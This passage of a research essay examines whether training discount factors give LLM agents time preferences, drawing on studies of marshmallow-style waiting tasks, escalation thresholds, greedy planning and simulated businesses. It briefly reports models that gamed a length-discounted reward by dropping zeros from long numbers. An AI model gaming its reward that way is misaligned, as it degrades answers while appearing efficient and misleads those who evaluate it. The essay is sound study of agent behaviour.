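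The 9-billion-parameter model used 24 turns on hard tasks instead of 31, and its success rate fell from 19.4 to 9.8 per cent on hard tasks and from 95.2 to 88.6 per cent on easy ones. The drop in success rate appears to grow with model size, but results for the two larger models varied considerably between the three training runs with a discount factor of 0.95.

A milder discount can shorten answers at little or no cost. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γ once for each token of reasoning. They show that when γ is close enough to 1, the value of a way of answering is approximately

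p × (1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1))

Here p is the chance of success and L is the average length of a successful attempt. The chance of success matters most, and length matters only when the chances of success are equal.

Suppose one approach is right 80 per cent of the time and takes 200 tokens, while another is right 78 per cent of the time and takes 100. At a γ of 0.9999, the more accurate approach has the higher discounted value (0.784 against 0.772). At a γ of 0.999, the shorter approach has the higher value (0.706 against 0.655).

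On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, discounting shortened the answers of a Qwen2.5 model by 22 per cent and those of a Llama 3 model by 13 per cent, with no loss of accuracy. On olympiad problems, it shortened the answers of a larger model, Phi-4, by a third, but accuracy fell slightly, from 36.9 to 35.7 per cent. Ayoub and colleagues chose the setting that gave the shortest answers while preserving accuracy in training, so these results show only that discounting can be harmless, not that it usually is. When the discount was applied to the whole response instead of only the reasoning, the models sometimes saved tokens by dropping zeros from long numbers.

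Ma and colleagues tested only discount factors of 0.95 and 1, so a value such as 0.99 might have made their agents quicker without making them fail. But even when they discounted only the groups in which every attempt succeeded, so that training favored shorter successes, the two larger models completed about four percentage points fewer tasks than without discounting. An approach that takes fewer turns on one task may skip checks that matter on another.

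### Why γ is not the model's time preference

γ applies to the training reward for the model's own actions, whereas time preference concerns the outcomes that the model chooses between. Suppose a model must recommend 100 dollars now or 110 in a year. Whichever it recommends, the training reward arrives at the end of its answer. If the two answers are equally long, γ reduces both rewards by the same factor and cancels out of the comparison. A model rewarded for sound financial advice would learn to apply the market interest rate whether its developer had set γ to 0.95 or to 1.

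Models' stated choices fit this argument. If γ set a model's time preference, training with a γ of 1 would produce models that don't discount at all. Yet every model in EconEvals discounted later payments, as did even the patient models in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*. This evidence is only suggestive, because developers don't always publish the γ they used.

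γ also counts steps, not hours or days. *VETTA* (2026), a training method for agents, uses one γ for turns and another for tokens, and its token count skips whatever the tools send back. A tool call that takes six hours therefore costs no more than one that takes a second. At 0.95 per turn, an agent that waits six hours in a single call keeps 95 per cent of the later reward, while one that makes six quick checks keeps 74 per cent. A person who dislikes waiting would rank these the other way round.

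γ directly distributes credit among the steps of an attempt, and even a low value can help produce a model that works well over many turns. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write fast programs for graphics chips and improve them over several turns. Each program received a score for correctness and speed, and each turn's credit was its own score plus the discounted scores of later turns. Of the settings they compared, this sum with a γ of 0.4 worked best over eight turns. The resulting model started with weaker programs than models trained with other settings did, but improved more.

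A γ of 0.4 gives an effective horizon of less than two turns. This result makes sense if γ is a way of assigning credit, but it would be strange if γ measured patience. A correct program that runs as fast as the baseline scores 1.3, so a failed draft on the previous turn receives 0.4 × 1.3 = 0.52. That is enough to encourage useful drafts without giving every early turn full credit for a success many turns later.

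Setting γ to 0 does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) describes a test in which one action always raises the current reward but lowers the next one. A learner trained with a γ of 0 should always take that action, but some learning algorithms produced agents that gave up the immediate gain. Methods that limit planning across steps, such as *MONA* (2025), therefore depend on more than the value of γ.

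What the reward measures can matter more than the discount factor. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) discusses recommender systems that choose each video separately but score it by the user's expected watch time over the whole session. With repeated retraining, such a system can end up maximizing session watch time almost as if it had planned ahead. The paper concludes that the system's effective horizon is best thought of as the longest horizon among its measures of success.

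### What training could still pass on

γ can produce behaviour that looks like a time preference, although it is not one. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) varied the per-token γ while training a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems. The table shows the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, for each γ applied to the correctness reward. A separate penalty for repetition always used a γ of 0.99.

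| γ for correctness, per token | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 57.8 per cent |
| 0.999 | 55.2 per cent |
| 0.99 | 47.9 per cent |

Training at 0.99 made the model worse, since it had scored 50.4 per cent before reinforcement learning. The trained model also abandoned approaches more quickly when they did not seem to lead straight to an answer, which the paper calls "short-term thinking". The suggested cause is that only the last few tokens before the answer received much credit. At a γ of 0.99, a useful idea 500 tokens before the answer receives less than 1 per cent of the final reward. The model may therefore have failed to learn which early steps were valuable, without coming to value later success any less.

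Developers can also encourage haste while keeping γ at 1. Yang and colleagues describe one method that gives no reward to answers above a token limit, which is lowered during training, and another that applies a penalty that grows with the excess length. Ayoub and colleagues note that a small penalty per step is equivalent to discounting in tasks with a single reward for success. The match is less exact for failed attempts, because a discounted reward of zero stays zero however long the attempt lasts, while a penalty per step makes a long failure worse than a short one. An agent trained with a step penalty could therefore also learn to give up early.

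A reward based on length can favour speed only when the answer is correct. In the Llama experiments, a correct answer scored 2 if it was very short and 1 if it used the whole allowance, while a wrong answer scored −10 and 0 respectively. This encourages a model to finish quickly when it is confident and to keep working when it isn't, which is closer to weighing the value of further thought than to impatience.

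Limits on the number of turns may also shape an agent's habits. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that trained agents outperformed the original model mainly because they were better at carrying out long tasks and recovering from errors. With fewer turns available, this advantage could shrink or even reverse, since recovering from errors takes extra turns. It is less clear whether an agent trained under a tight limit would keep hurrying once the limit was lifted. Baronio and colleagues trained their final model with four turns per task, and it still made good use of eight. But the experimenters set the number of turns, so the model never had to decide whether to continue.

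If an episode ends before an action's consequences arrive, training gives those consequences no weight, whatever the value of γ. Suppose the agent from the first example trains on failed imports of sales figures, and each episode ends with a check that today's figures have arrived. Restarting the job passes the check in 2 turns, and a permanent repair passes it in 30. At a γ of 1, both earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor the repair. At a γ of 0.95, the discounted reward is 0.90 for the restart and 0.21 for the repair.

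If the check also runs tomorrow's import, the restart fails and gets no reward, so the repair is the better choice whether γ is 0.95 or 1. A developer who wanted the agent to make permanent repairs would gain more by extending the check than by raising γ.

Finally, models learn about patience from human writing before reinforcement learning begins. They can draw on this knowledge when they answer questions about money, as one model in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* reported doing. Qwen3 models can also adjust their answers to fit a particular kind of person. When they were told to answer the Kirby questionnaire as a heroin user, k rose from 0.0025 to 0.0041 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.0016 to 0.0025 for the 8-billion-parameter model. Both rises are about 1.6-fold, less than one step on the questionnaire's scale, but γ cannot explain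 them because the models were not retrained.

### An experiment to connect training with choices

No published experiment appears to have varied γ or episode length and measured how the trained models choose between sooner and later payoffs. The Llama experiment comes closest, but it measured only accuracy and reasoning.

A suitable experiment would train copies of one open model on the same agent tasks. The first set of copies would have a γ of 0.9, 0.95, 0.99 or 1 per turn, with the same limit on turns. The second set would have a γ of 1 but a limit of 10, 20 or 50 turns. The third set would differ only in whether the final check covered the next day's results. Each condition would need several training runs, since Ma and colleagues' completion rates at a γ of 0.95 varied by several percentage points from run to run.

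The researchers could then test every copy, and the original model, on choices about money. EconEvals would detect small changes around ordinary interest rates, but its one-month offers stop at 105 dollars. If training at 0.95 per turn somehow became a discount of 5 per cent a day, a model would choose 100 dollars now over anything less than 466 dollars in 30 days. Mráz and Shenk's test covers much larger ratios between the two payments. It combines eight ratios with 12 delays and eight scales, for a total of 768 prompts, so it can also separate the effect of the ratio from that of the size of the sums.

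A second test would express the delay in turns. In an unfamiliar task, the agent would choose between 50 points now and 100 points after 20 turns. If the agent applied its training γ to such choices, a copy trained with γ = 0.95 would value the later payoff at 36 points and take the 50, while a copy trained with γ = 0.99 would value it at 82 points and wait. Replacing the 20 turns with 20 days would show whether any impatience about turns extended to calendar time.

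The researchers would have to give all the copies the same allowance for reasoning during these tests. Otherwise, a copy that had learned to write less might choose differently because it had thought less, just as GPT-4 chose differently when it answered without reasoning step by step. Some questions should also tell each copy which interest rate to use, so the researchers can check that training had not damaged its arithmetic.

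If the discount factor γ changed an agent's choices about turns but not about money, a financial questionnaire would be a poor test of its haste. If only the turn limit or the scope of the final check mattered, developers would have to look for the source of an agent's impatience in the design of its training tasks.

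## Choosing to wait over many steps

On a questionnaire, a model makes each choice once, but an agent in the middle of a six-hour repair can abandon it at any step. Once the agent has restarted the job or handed in unfinished work, it often can't go back to waiting.

A small chance of taking the quick option at each step adds up over a long task. An agent with a 1 per cent chance per step has an 82 per cent chance of waiting through 20 steps, but only a 37 per cent chance of waiting through 100. To have a 90 per cent chance of lasting 100 steps, it would need a risk of about 0.1 per cent per step. Because language models usually sample their words at random, even one that strongly favours waiting may carry a small risk of this kind. A questionnaire would barely detect it, since a model that chose the later payment 99 times out of 100 would look almost perfectly patient.

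### Three clocks

An agent's delays can be measured by the dates stated in its prompt, the number of steps it takes, or real elapsed time. In the questions about money, "30 days" is only a phrase in the prompt. The training discount factor γ applies per step. Whether the sales figures arrive before the morning meeting depends on real time.

These clocks diverge in ordinary use. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) examined 35,037 coding sessions and found that the median session spent 20 per cent of its lifetime running the model or its tools. It was idle the rest of the time, for example while a person decided whether to approve an action. Most idle intervals lasted one to ten minutes, but some lasted overnight. Unless its input indicates the time, an agent cannot distinguish a ten-hour gap between steps from a ten-second one.

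Agents can handle a limit on steps much better than a limit on time. Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, had pairs of agents negotiate a job offer. With a limit of five to nine turns, GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached a deal in at least 98 per cent of negotiations. With a limit of four to six minutes, stated once at the start, it reached a deal in only 4 per cent. The agents exchanged about seven messages in that time, which had been enough to reach a deal under a turn limit.

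Telling the agents at every turn how many seconds remained raised the share of deals to 32 per cent. A repeated reminder to act with urgency raised it more, even though it gave no number, so not knowing the time left was only part of the problem. The agents also had trouble using a deadline to decide when to settle. Time information raised GPT-4.1's share of deals from 44.7 to 72.0 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever reached a deal with or without it.

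*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models check information again when it has become stale. Even with a timestamp on every message, none of the 18 models scored above 65 per cent for agreement with people about when to check again, where guessing would score 50. The models checked more often in longer conversations, with or without timestamps, which suggests that they use the number of turns in place of elapsed time.

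Developers can leave part of the timekeeping to the software around the model. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) quotes the instructions for a tool that lets a coding agent set how many seconds to wait before resuming work. Under these instructions, an agent checking on an eight-minute job should sleep twice, for about 270 seconds each time, instead of checking every minute.

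### A marshmallow test for agents

The largest experiment on repeated waiting represents time only through the prompt's clock and the agent's steps. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapts the marshmallow test into a task with 20 steps, each described to the agent as a minute. At every step, the agent must answer either "I eat the marshmallow", which earns one unit of reward and ends the run, or "I wait". An agent that waits to the end earns two units.

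Bogdanov and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o mini, Qwen3-235B, GPT-OSS-20B, DeepSeek 3.1, Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small. Only some agents could see what others in their group had chosen. The prompt cast the agent as a child, an adult or a senior, or gave no age. It also described the agent as craving sweets, liking them or being neutral about them, or gave no preference. The agent either had to use a tool for asking itself questions before answering or could ignore it. Combining these variations gave 64 conditions for each model.

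In 84,540 runs, 17.6 per cent of agents claimed the single unit early, including 6.2 per cent at the first step. The 17.6 per cent appears to be an average over conditions, because the 14,025 early claims make up 16.6 per cent of all runs. Gemini made 4,545 of the 13,780 early claims whose stated reasons fitted the researchers' categories, while GPT-4o mini made only 15.

Bogdanov and colleagues used survival analysis, a set of methods for data on how long something lasts, to study when agents gave in. A survival curve shows the share of agents still waiting after each step. The hazard at a step is the share of agents that claim at that step, out of those that have waited until then. The hazard here is the risk that the agent stops waiting for the payoff, whereas in the derivation of the hyperbola from an unknown risk it was the risk of losing the payoff.

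After the first step, 93.8 per cent of agents were still waiting, and 82.4 per cent lasted to the end. The share of those remaining after the first step that went on to finish is therefore 0.824/0.938, or 0.878. If the hazard h was the same at each of the other 19 steps, then

(1 − h)^19 = 0.878

and h is about 0.007. The risk was thus about 0.7 per cent per step after the first, roughly a ninth of the risk at the first. Even this would matter in a longer task. If it stayed constant for 100 steps, only 48 per cent of agents would reach the end.

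The lower hazard after the first step could arise without any agent becoming more patient. If some models in some roles claim almost at once and others never do, the average hazard falls as the first group drops out. The average also hides differences between models. Gemini and DeepSeek made most of their early claims in the first few steps, whereas Llama and Devstral had a second rise in the last six.

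Time preference cannot easily explain that late rise. At the first step, an exponential discounter would take the single unit if its δ were below about 0.966 per step, and a hyperbolic discounter would take it if its k were above 0.05 per step. But the single unit is available at every step, while the wait for the two units gets shorter. An agent with a fixed discount function that prefers to wait at first should therefore prefer waiting more strongly at each later step, and even a naive agent with present bias has no reason to switch. Steep discounting could explain claims at the first step, but later claims need another explanation, such as random sampling or the role the agent is playing.

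### Roles, peers and required deliberation

In *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026) report results on the same task for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone. In 19,200 runs, 24.1 per cent of agents claimed early. Claims at the first step occurred in 12.5 per cent of all runs. These are probably the Gemini runs from the larger experiment, since both datasets contain 15 invalid runs and similar numbers of early claims by Gemini. The companion study therefore does not independently confirm the larger one.

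The table gives odds ratios from both studies. An odds ratio is the factor by which a condition multiplies the odds of claiming at any given step.

| Condition | Compared with | Eight models | Gemini alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | Adult | 8.65 | 66.3 |
| Senior | Adult | 5.60 | 7.55 |
| Likes sweets | Craves sweets | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Neutral about sweets | Craves sweets | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| No mention of liking sweets | Craves sweets | 0.24 | 0.19 |
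| Cannot see others' choices | Can see them | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Must question itself | May question itself | 1.10 | 1.42 |

The assigned role had by far the largest effect. Multiplying the odds by 8.65 would raise a risk of 0.7 per cent per step to nearly 6 per cent and cut the chance of lasting another 19 steps from 88 per cent to about a third. When the researchers removed both the age and the attitude to sweets, almost every agent waited to the end.

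Seeing other agents' choices made no significant difference across the eight models, although it made Gemini claim more often. Agents that could see their peers' choices cited them in 5 per cent of their explanations for claiming. Agents required to question themselves were slightly more likely to claim. Manakina and colleagues suggest that the questions may draw attention to the temptation.

Bogdanov and colleagues also report that denser reasoning went with more self-contradiction. They counted words such as "because", "if" and "however" in the explanations of agents that claimed early, then looked for explanations that favoured both waiting and claiming. Such explanations made up 0.43 per cent of the quarter with the fewest of these words and 1.89 per cent of the quarter with the most. The relationship is very weak, with a rank correlation of 0.040. An explanation that weighs both options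 is also likely to contain "however" and something in favour of each, so the measure may count balanced reasoning as contradiction. The analysis leaves out agents that waited to the end, so it cannot show whether denser reasoning makes an agent less likely to finish.

### What an early claim measures

The agent loses nothing by waiting in this experiment, because it has no other work to do, uses up no budget that matters to it, and runs no stated risk of losing the larger reward. An agent whose only goal was to get more units would wait, and nearly all the agents did so when they were given no role to play. An agent told that it is a child who craves sweets may claim early because such a child would, so the result may measure how well a model plays a part.

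The agents' explanations support this reading. Those playing children cited impulse or craving in 54 per cent of cases, while those playing seniors cited costs and benefits in 64 per cent. About a fifth of explanations in the last six steps cited fatigue, although a model does not get tired of waiting. Bogdanov and colleagues think the models have probably learned how people write about self-control. The rules allow the agent to eat at any time, and no agent had promised to wait, yet the researchers treat eating early as a failure of consistency.

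Waiting also depends on trust. For a chooser that values two units twice as much as one, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of receiving them is above one half. Kidd, Palmeri and Aslin (2013), in *Rational snacking*, showed that trust strongly affects how long children wait. Before the marshmallow test, an adult twice promised 28 children better art materials. Half of the children received them, and the others received only an apology. Children who had received the materials waited 12 minutes and 2 seconds on average, and 9 of 14 lasted the full 15 minutes. The others waited 3 minutes and 2 seconds on average, and only 1 of 14 lasted the full time.

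The language model agents had no earlier experience with whoever was promising the second marshmallow. Researchers could add a few earlier promises, kept for some agents and broken for others, and remove the personas. They could also charge a small amount for each step, so that an agent would gain something by stopping. Newer models would also be worth testing, since Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 date from 2024 and several of the eight models tested are small.

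### Waiting for information

An agent at work may learn something while waiting that changes its decision, which is often a better reason to wait than a larger reward at a fixed date. Suppose an action has a 0.6 chance of gaining 100 and a 0.4 chance of losing 120. Acting now has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 = 12. If the agent first asks someone who knows the outcome, it can act if the action would succeed and do nothing otherwise. Asking first is therefore worth 0.6 × 100 = 60, multiplied by the discount weight for the time the answer takes. This is better than acting now if the weight is above 12/60, or 0.2.

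Few of the discount rates measured in models are steep enough to rule out asking. The weight on a delayed reward stays above 0.2 for 80 days at a k of 0.05 per day, and for almost seven years at 0.0016, the rate for Claude and Gemini on the Kirby questionnaire. If an agent treats delays in its tasks as it treats delays in receiving money, it is unlikely to skip the question out of impatience.

Patience matters more when the agent is nearly certain of success. If the chance of success is 0.95, acting now is worth 89 and asking first is worth 95 times the discount weight. Asking first is better only if the weight exceeds about 0.94, which at a k of 0.05 allows a delay of about 32 hours.

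Interrupting someone also has a downside. In the original example, an immediate answer adds 48 to the value of acting, so the agent should ask only if the interruption subtracts less than that. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) defines the value of asking in much the same way, as the expected reward of acting after the answer minus a penalty for asking. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested such a rule in four settings, including medical diagnosis and flight booking. It matched or outperformed the best hand-tuned confidence thresholds.

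When a person doesn't answer promptly, it can be sensible to wait a while and then give up. *Rational Temporal Predictions Can Underlie Apparent Failures to Delay Gratification* explains that when the end of a wait is uncertain, the expected time remaining can grow as the wait goes on. Suppose a colleague replies within ten minutes if at work and after 16 hours if not, and the two are equally likely. The expected time remaining is about eight hours at first but almost 16 after ten minutes without a reply. An agent that waits ten minutes and then acts might seem to have lost patience when it has only updated its estimate. Agents in the marshmallow test had no such reason to stop, because they knew when the wait would end.

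DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, study the choice between acting and handing a decision to a person. With p for the agent's chance of being right, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of an error. The agent should hand over the decision when this exceeds the cost of the person's time, which happens when

p < 1 − (cost of the person's time)/(cost of an error)

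If an error costs four times as much as the person's time, the threshold is 75 per cent.

In one study, eight models made predictions, for example about whether a lender would approve a loan, and were told how accurate a simple statistical rule was in similar cases. The estimated accuracy at which each model was equally likely to act and to hand the decision to a person ranged from 53 per cent for GPT-5 mini to more than 100 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. The fitted lines for those last two models imply that they would hand over most decisions even if the prediction were certain to be right. The prompts did not describe any delay in reaching the person, so time preference is an unlikely cause of these differences, though someone who saw only how rarely GPT-5 mini handed over decisions might mistake its behaviour for impatience.

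The thresholds were also easy to change. Telling GPT-5 mini that an error was four times as bad as handing over, and having it reason for longer, raised its share of correct decisions from 64.7 to 87.1 per cent. Training a small Qwen model on worked examples of how to weigh errors against handing over made nearly all its decisions correct, including those in a domain absent from the training data.

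### When agents ask, pause and reschedule

In longer tasks, agents often fail to ask for information they need. The coding agents in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) performed well with complete instructions. When the instructions had gaps and the agents had to decide whether to ask about them, none recovered more than a fraction of that performance. Some were confident in a wrong assumption, while others recognised their uncertainty and still made the error. Such failures may occur because agents choose greedily, taking the action that looks best at the current step without evaluating what follows.

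Agents can also ask a question too late for the answer to help. According to *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), information about a task's goal helped only in roughly the first 10 per cent of a run, while information about its inputs remained useful until about halfway. In 300 sessions where agents chose when to ask, they asked about goals far too late, and one frontier model never asked.

Agents can also be too persistent. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied coding tasks that become impossible to finish without outside help, using 19,371 runs from eight frontier models. In nearly every run that needed help, the agent found enough evidence of this, usually within a few steps, but in about a third of these runs it continued until its budget ran out. Giving the agents a tool for requesting help reduced that share from 34.0 to 6.7 per cent. The size of the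 drop suggests that many agents had continued because they lacked an obvious way to stop and ask, though they would have looked patient if judged by their number of steps.

Waiting can be expensive for a working agent, unlike in the marshmallow test. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 tasks that required watching a simulated website, such as applying for a job when a suitable vacancy appeared. Agents completed 46 to 75 per cent of the tasks, depending on the model and its tools. When the researchers stretched the tasks to 40 minutes, GPT-5.4 cost $4.65 and completed 56 per cent with a tool that let it sleep for a chosen time and then look again. With a tool that woke it when the page appeared to meet a condition, it cost $0.48 and completed 69 per cent. An agent that can only sleep and look again has more reason to stop early, whatever its time preference.

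Agents also have trouble keeping track of what they are waiting for. In *AsyncTool* (2026), they performed clearly worse when tools were slow to respond and they had several tasks to manage. *Words to World* (2026) tested how well agents control physical devices. On 15 tasks with timing requirements, Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 5, met all the requirements on ten, and OpenAI's Codex did so on eight. Both often scheduled an action for later but failed to bring the device into the required state by then.

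*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do et al., 2026) tested whether agents that help without being asked can choose the right time to do so. Its simulated scenarios last seven to ten days. In one, a user has 20 minutes free on Tuesday, but reviewing a purchase takes 10 minutes and discussing its warranty takes 20. Orders close at noon, but the user can add the warranty within the next 30 days. The agent should therefore deal with the purchase at once and postpone the warranty until Sunday.

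Claude Opus 5 scored 51.7 per cent for doing urgent work first and deferring the rest, and the other eight models scored below 20 per cent. In the main tests, Oh and colleagues ran the models without extended reasoning, but GPT-5.6 Sol still had substantial gaps with it turned on. Moving Opus 5 from Claude Code to another agent program, OpenClaw, raised its score by 21.1 per cent. Since the software around a model can affect its score, a low score need not reflect a preference for acting now.

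People often want an agent to wait. In a study of 30 participants by Oh and colleagues, participants accepted correct help 26.7 per cent of the time when it competed with their current work, but accepted help prepared overnight 97.8 per cent of the time, even if it needed correcting in the morning. When the immediate help would take only ten minutes to review and not interfere with anything else, 64.4 per cent still preferred to have it later.

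## Telling discounting apart from a failure to plan

If an agent restarts a failed import of sales figures and the import fails again the next night, the agent may be impatient, or it may not have foreseen the second failure. It may also have followed the most visible instruction, such as a line at the top of the prompt asking for the figures as soon as possible.

The agent's action log would look the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Making the agent more patient won't help if it expects the job to keep running after the restart, nor will better forecasts if it already correctly predicts that the job will fail and restarts it anyway.

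### A test for each cause

The three causes predict different reactions to small changes in the task.

| Change to the task | Agent cares less about later outcomes | Agent did not foresee the failure | Agent follows the most visible instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| State in the prompt that a restarted job will fail again | Still restarts | Repairs | Still restarts |
| State it, and vary the date of the failure but not the number of steps | Repairs if the failure is near, restarts if it is distant | Repairs at every date | Restarts at every date |
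| Move an existing request for reliability above the request for speed | No change | No change | Repairs |

In the first test, a model may treat the added sentence as a hint about what the user wants. An experimenter can avoid this by asking a separate copy of the agent what will happen after a restart. If the copy predicts the failure and the original restarts anyway, the agent was able to predict the failure, though it may not have done so without being asked.

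In the second test, the prompt should state that the failure is certain, since a distant failure might otherwise seem less likely. The number of steps should stay fixed because a longer wait usually involves more steps, and an agent whose training penalised long attempts might avoid a 30-step repair however quickly it took effect. The experimenter can lengthen only the delay by making one tool call take six hours instead of ten minutes.

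### Greedy choice and lookahead

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that many agents' failures on long tasks come from choosing greedily. The paper models step-by-step reasoning as a rule that scores each available action by how good it looks now and takes the highest-scoring one.

The paper proves that the loss from this rule can be arbitrarily large. If the agent scores action a above action b, one can build a task in which a leads to a state whose only exit gives no reward, while b leads to a state whose only exit gives a reward of M. The agent takes a and gets no reward. Its scores do not depend on M, so raising M increases the loss without changing the choice.

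Time preference can't explain this mistake. Neither action gives a reward at the first step, so an agent that foresaw both outcomes would choose b if it gave any weight to a reward one step away. Tasks built this way test foresight almost independently of impatience.

However, the proof concerns only the worst case, since it fixes the scores first and then constructs a task on which they fail. A model that first writes out where each action leads may score b higher and avoid this failure, so only experiments can show how often models choose greedily.

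In the main experiment, agents answered questions by following links through a database of facts, for example from a film to its director and then to the director's birthplace. Each question came with a part of the database that contained a path to the answer. Wang and colleagues looked for traps among the possible first links. A trap was a link that had one of the best immediate scores but made the answer unreachable or much further away, when another first link still led to it.

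| Method | Chose a trap at the first step | Average step of the first error | Reached the answer after an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 55.6 per cent | 1.6 | 5.4 per cent |
| Beam search | 71.9 per cent | 2.0 | 11.4 per cent |
| Short lookahead | 23.6 per cent | 2.8 | 22.4 per cent |
| FLARE | 17.8 per cent | 3.2 | 29.7 per cent |

Beam search keeps the eight best partial paths instead of one. It fell into more traps than the one-step method, since keeping more paths doesn't help if the search ranks them by the same immediate scores. Short lookahead simulates two steps before choosing. FLARE, the paper's proposed method, simulates several futures up to three steps deep, scores each as a whole and credits the result to the first action. It then takes one step and plans again.

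The first step mattered most. When the researchers forced a correct first step, all the methods did about equally well, and when they forced a trap as the first step, all of them failed. On a set of complex questions, average accuracy rose from 59.8 per cent with one-step choice to 66.5 per cent with short lookahead and 71.8 per cent with FLARE.

These experiments used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 by default, and also tested its 70-billion-parameter version, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, all from 2024. Newer models that reason at length can consider consequences without a separate search procedure. One of the paper's results suggests that training can provide much of the benefit of search. On simulated household tasks, an agent trained by reinforcement learning and allowed to think succeeded 77.4 per cent of the time, compared with 77.8 per cent for an agent with FLARE and 61.3 per cent for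 a step-by-step agent with neither.

Lookahead also has limits. If an agent looks k steps ahead in a task of H steps, and R is the largest reward available at any step, Wang and colleagues prove that it can lose at least

R × (H − 1)/(k + 1), with the fraction rounded down

In a 100-step task, an agent that looks only three steps ahead can miss 24 of the largest rewards. An agent that sees all the rewards but gives full weight to the next three steps and none to the rest would make the same choices. Stating the later rewards in the prompt would distinguish the two, because it would give new information only to the agent with limited lookahead.

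### A deadline that only one option can meet

A simpler test is whether a model takes account of a deadline stated in the prompt. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* reports such a test on 30 models, each given 960 prompts. The models chose between 20,000 dollars in six months and 100,000, 300,000 or 500,000 dollars in ten years. Some prompts gave no deadline, and the others gave a deadline of between one month and 50 years.

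In the 288 prompts with a deadline of one, two or five years, only the six-month option could pay in time. These are the informative prompts, because even a perfectly patient model has no reason to choose a payment that arrives too late to count.

The researchers studied the internal activity of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. It chose the impossible payment 47 per cent of the time with a one-year deadline, 50 per cent with two years and 53 per cent with five. These rates were close to half because the model nearly always picked whichever option came first, and swapping the order changed its answer in at least 94 per cent of pairs. With no deadline, it chose the ten-year payment 96 per cent of the time, almost regardless of order. The model therefore had a stable preference for the long term but could not apply a deadline to it.

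The original Qwen3 model of the same size, answering without written reasoning, chose the impossible payment even more often, at rates of 55, 82 and 92 per cent for the three deadlines. Anyone who overlooked the deadline would call this model patient, so a failure to plan can look like patience as well as impatience.

Frontier models did far better. The Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and o3 chose the payment that could arrive in time in 95 to 100 per cent of cases. A very impatient model would also pass, because it would take the six-month payment whatever the deadline. But such impatience doesn't explain the results for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, which always chose the larger payment when the deadline was ten years.

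Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that the Claude models passed by following a crude rule of taking the earlier payment whenever the deadline was under ten years. The switch at ten years can't show this, because a model that correctly worked out which payment would arrive in time would also switch there. Deadlines of 20 and 50 years give better evidence, because both payments would arrive in time, yet the smaller Claude models' answers depended on the order of the options.

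Changing the payment dates would be a clearer test. If the payments came after six months and three years, both would arrive before a five-year deadline. A model that compared the dates could take the larger payment, while a model applying the ten-year rule would still take the smaller one.

### Investing early in a simulated business

Working agents usually have to discover the later consequences of their actions for themselves. In *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), each of 16 models ran a simulated software company three times, for 500 days each time. The company starts with a million dollars and no customers. Advertising and development cost money immediately, but the resulting revenue and changes in reputation can take weeks to appear. The score is the cash left on the last day, and a negative balance ends the run.

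In their best runs, Claude Fable 5 finished with $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 with $2.4 million. The other 13 models never finished with more than the $1 million they started with, and four of them went bankrupt in every run.

This score measures competence more than preference. Like the competency test that Fish and colleagues used, it sets the agent's goal in advance, and that goal gives early cash no value of its own. An agent that invests too little is either failing at the task or ignoring its goal.

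The simulation also measured foresight directly by having agents forecast each week how much cash they would have four weeks later. Over the first four weeks, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20, all of which went bankrupt in every run. The two stronger models also wrote programs to project customer losses and future cash, so some frontier agents look ahead explicitly. But this comparison covers only five models, and an agent's cash is easier to forecast if its spending is steady.

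The cause of Claude Opus 4.7's behavior is hard to infer from its actions alone. The model cut spending early, waited and protected its cash, and it finished its best run with about $71,000. An agent might hold on to its money like this because it is impatient, because it is avoiding bankruptcy, or because it underestimates the return on investment. The comparison of forecasts doesn't include Opus 4.7, so it can't help distinguish between these explanations.

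Even when the simulation was shortened to 50 days, every model tested still finished with less cash than it started with, although a shorter run leaves less time to recover early costs. An agent that cared mainly about cash in hand would have had little reason to spend it.

A similar ambiguity arises in a trading game in which players should buy productive assets early and convert their output into points later. *SidConArena* (Feng, Chen and He, 2026) describes an agent that made defensible choices each turn, conserving resources and balancing its stock, but acquired too few productive assets and finished weakly. The final score does not discount for time, and the researchers interpret the result as a failure to connect decisions across turns.

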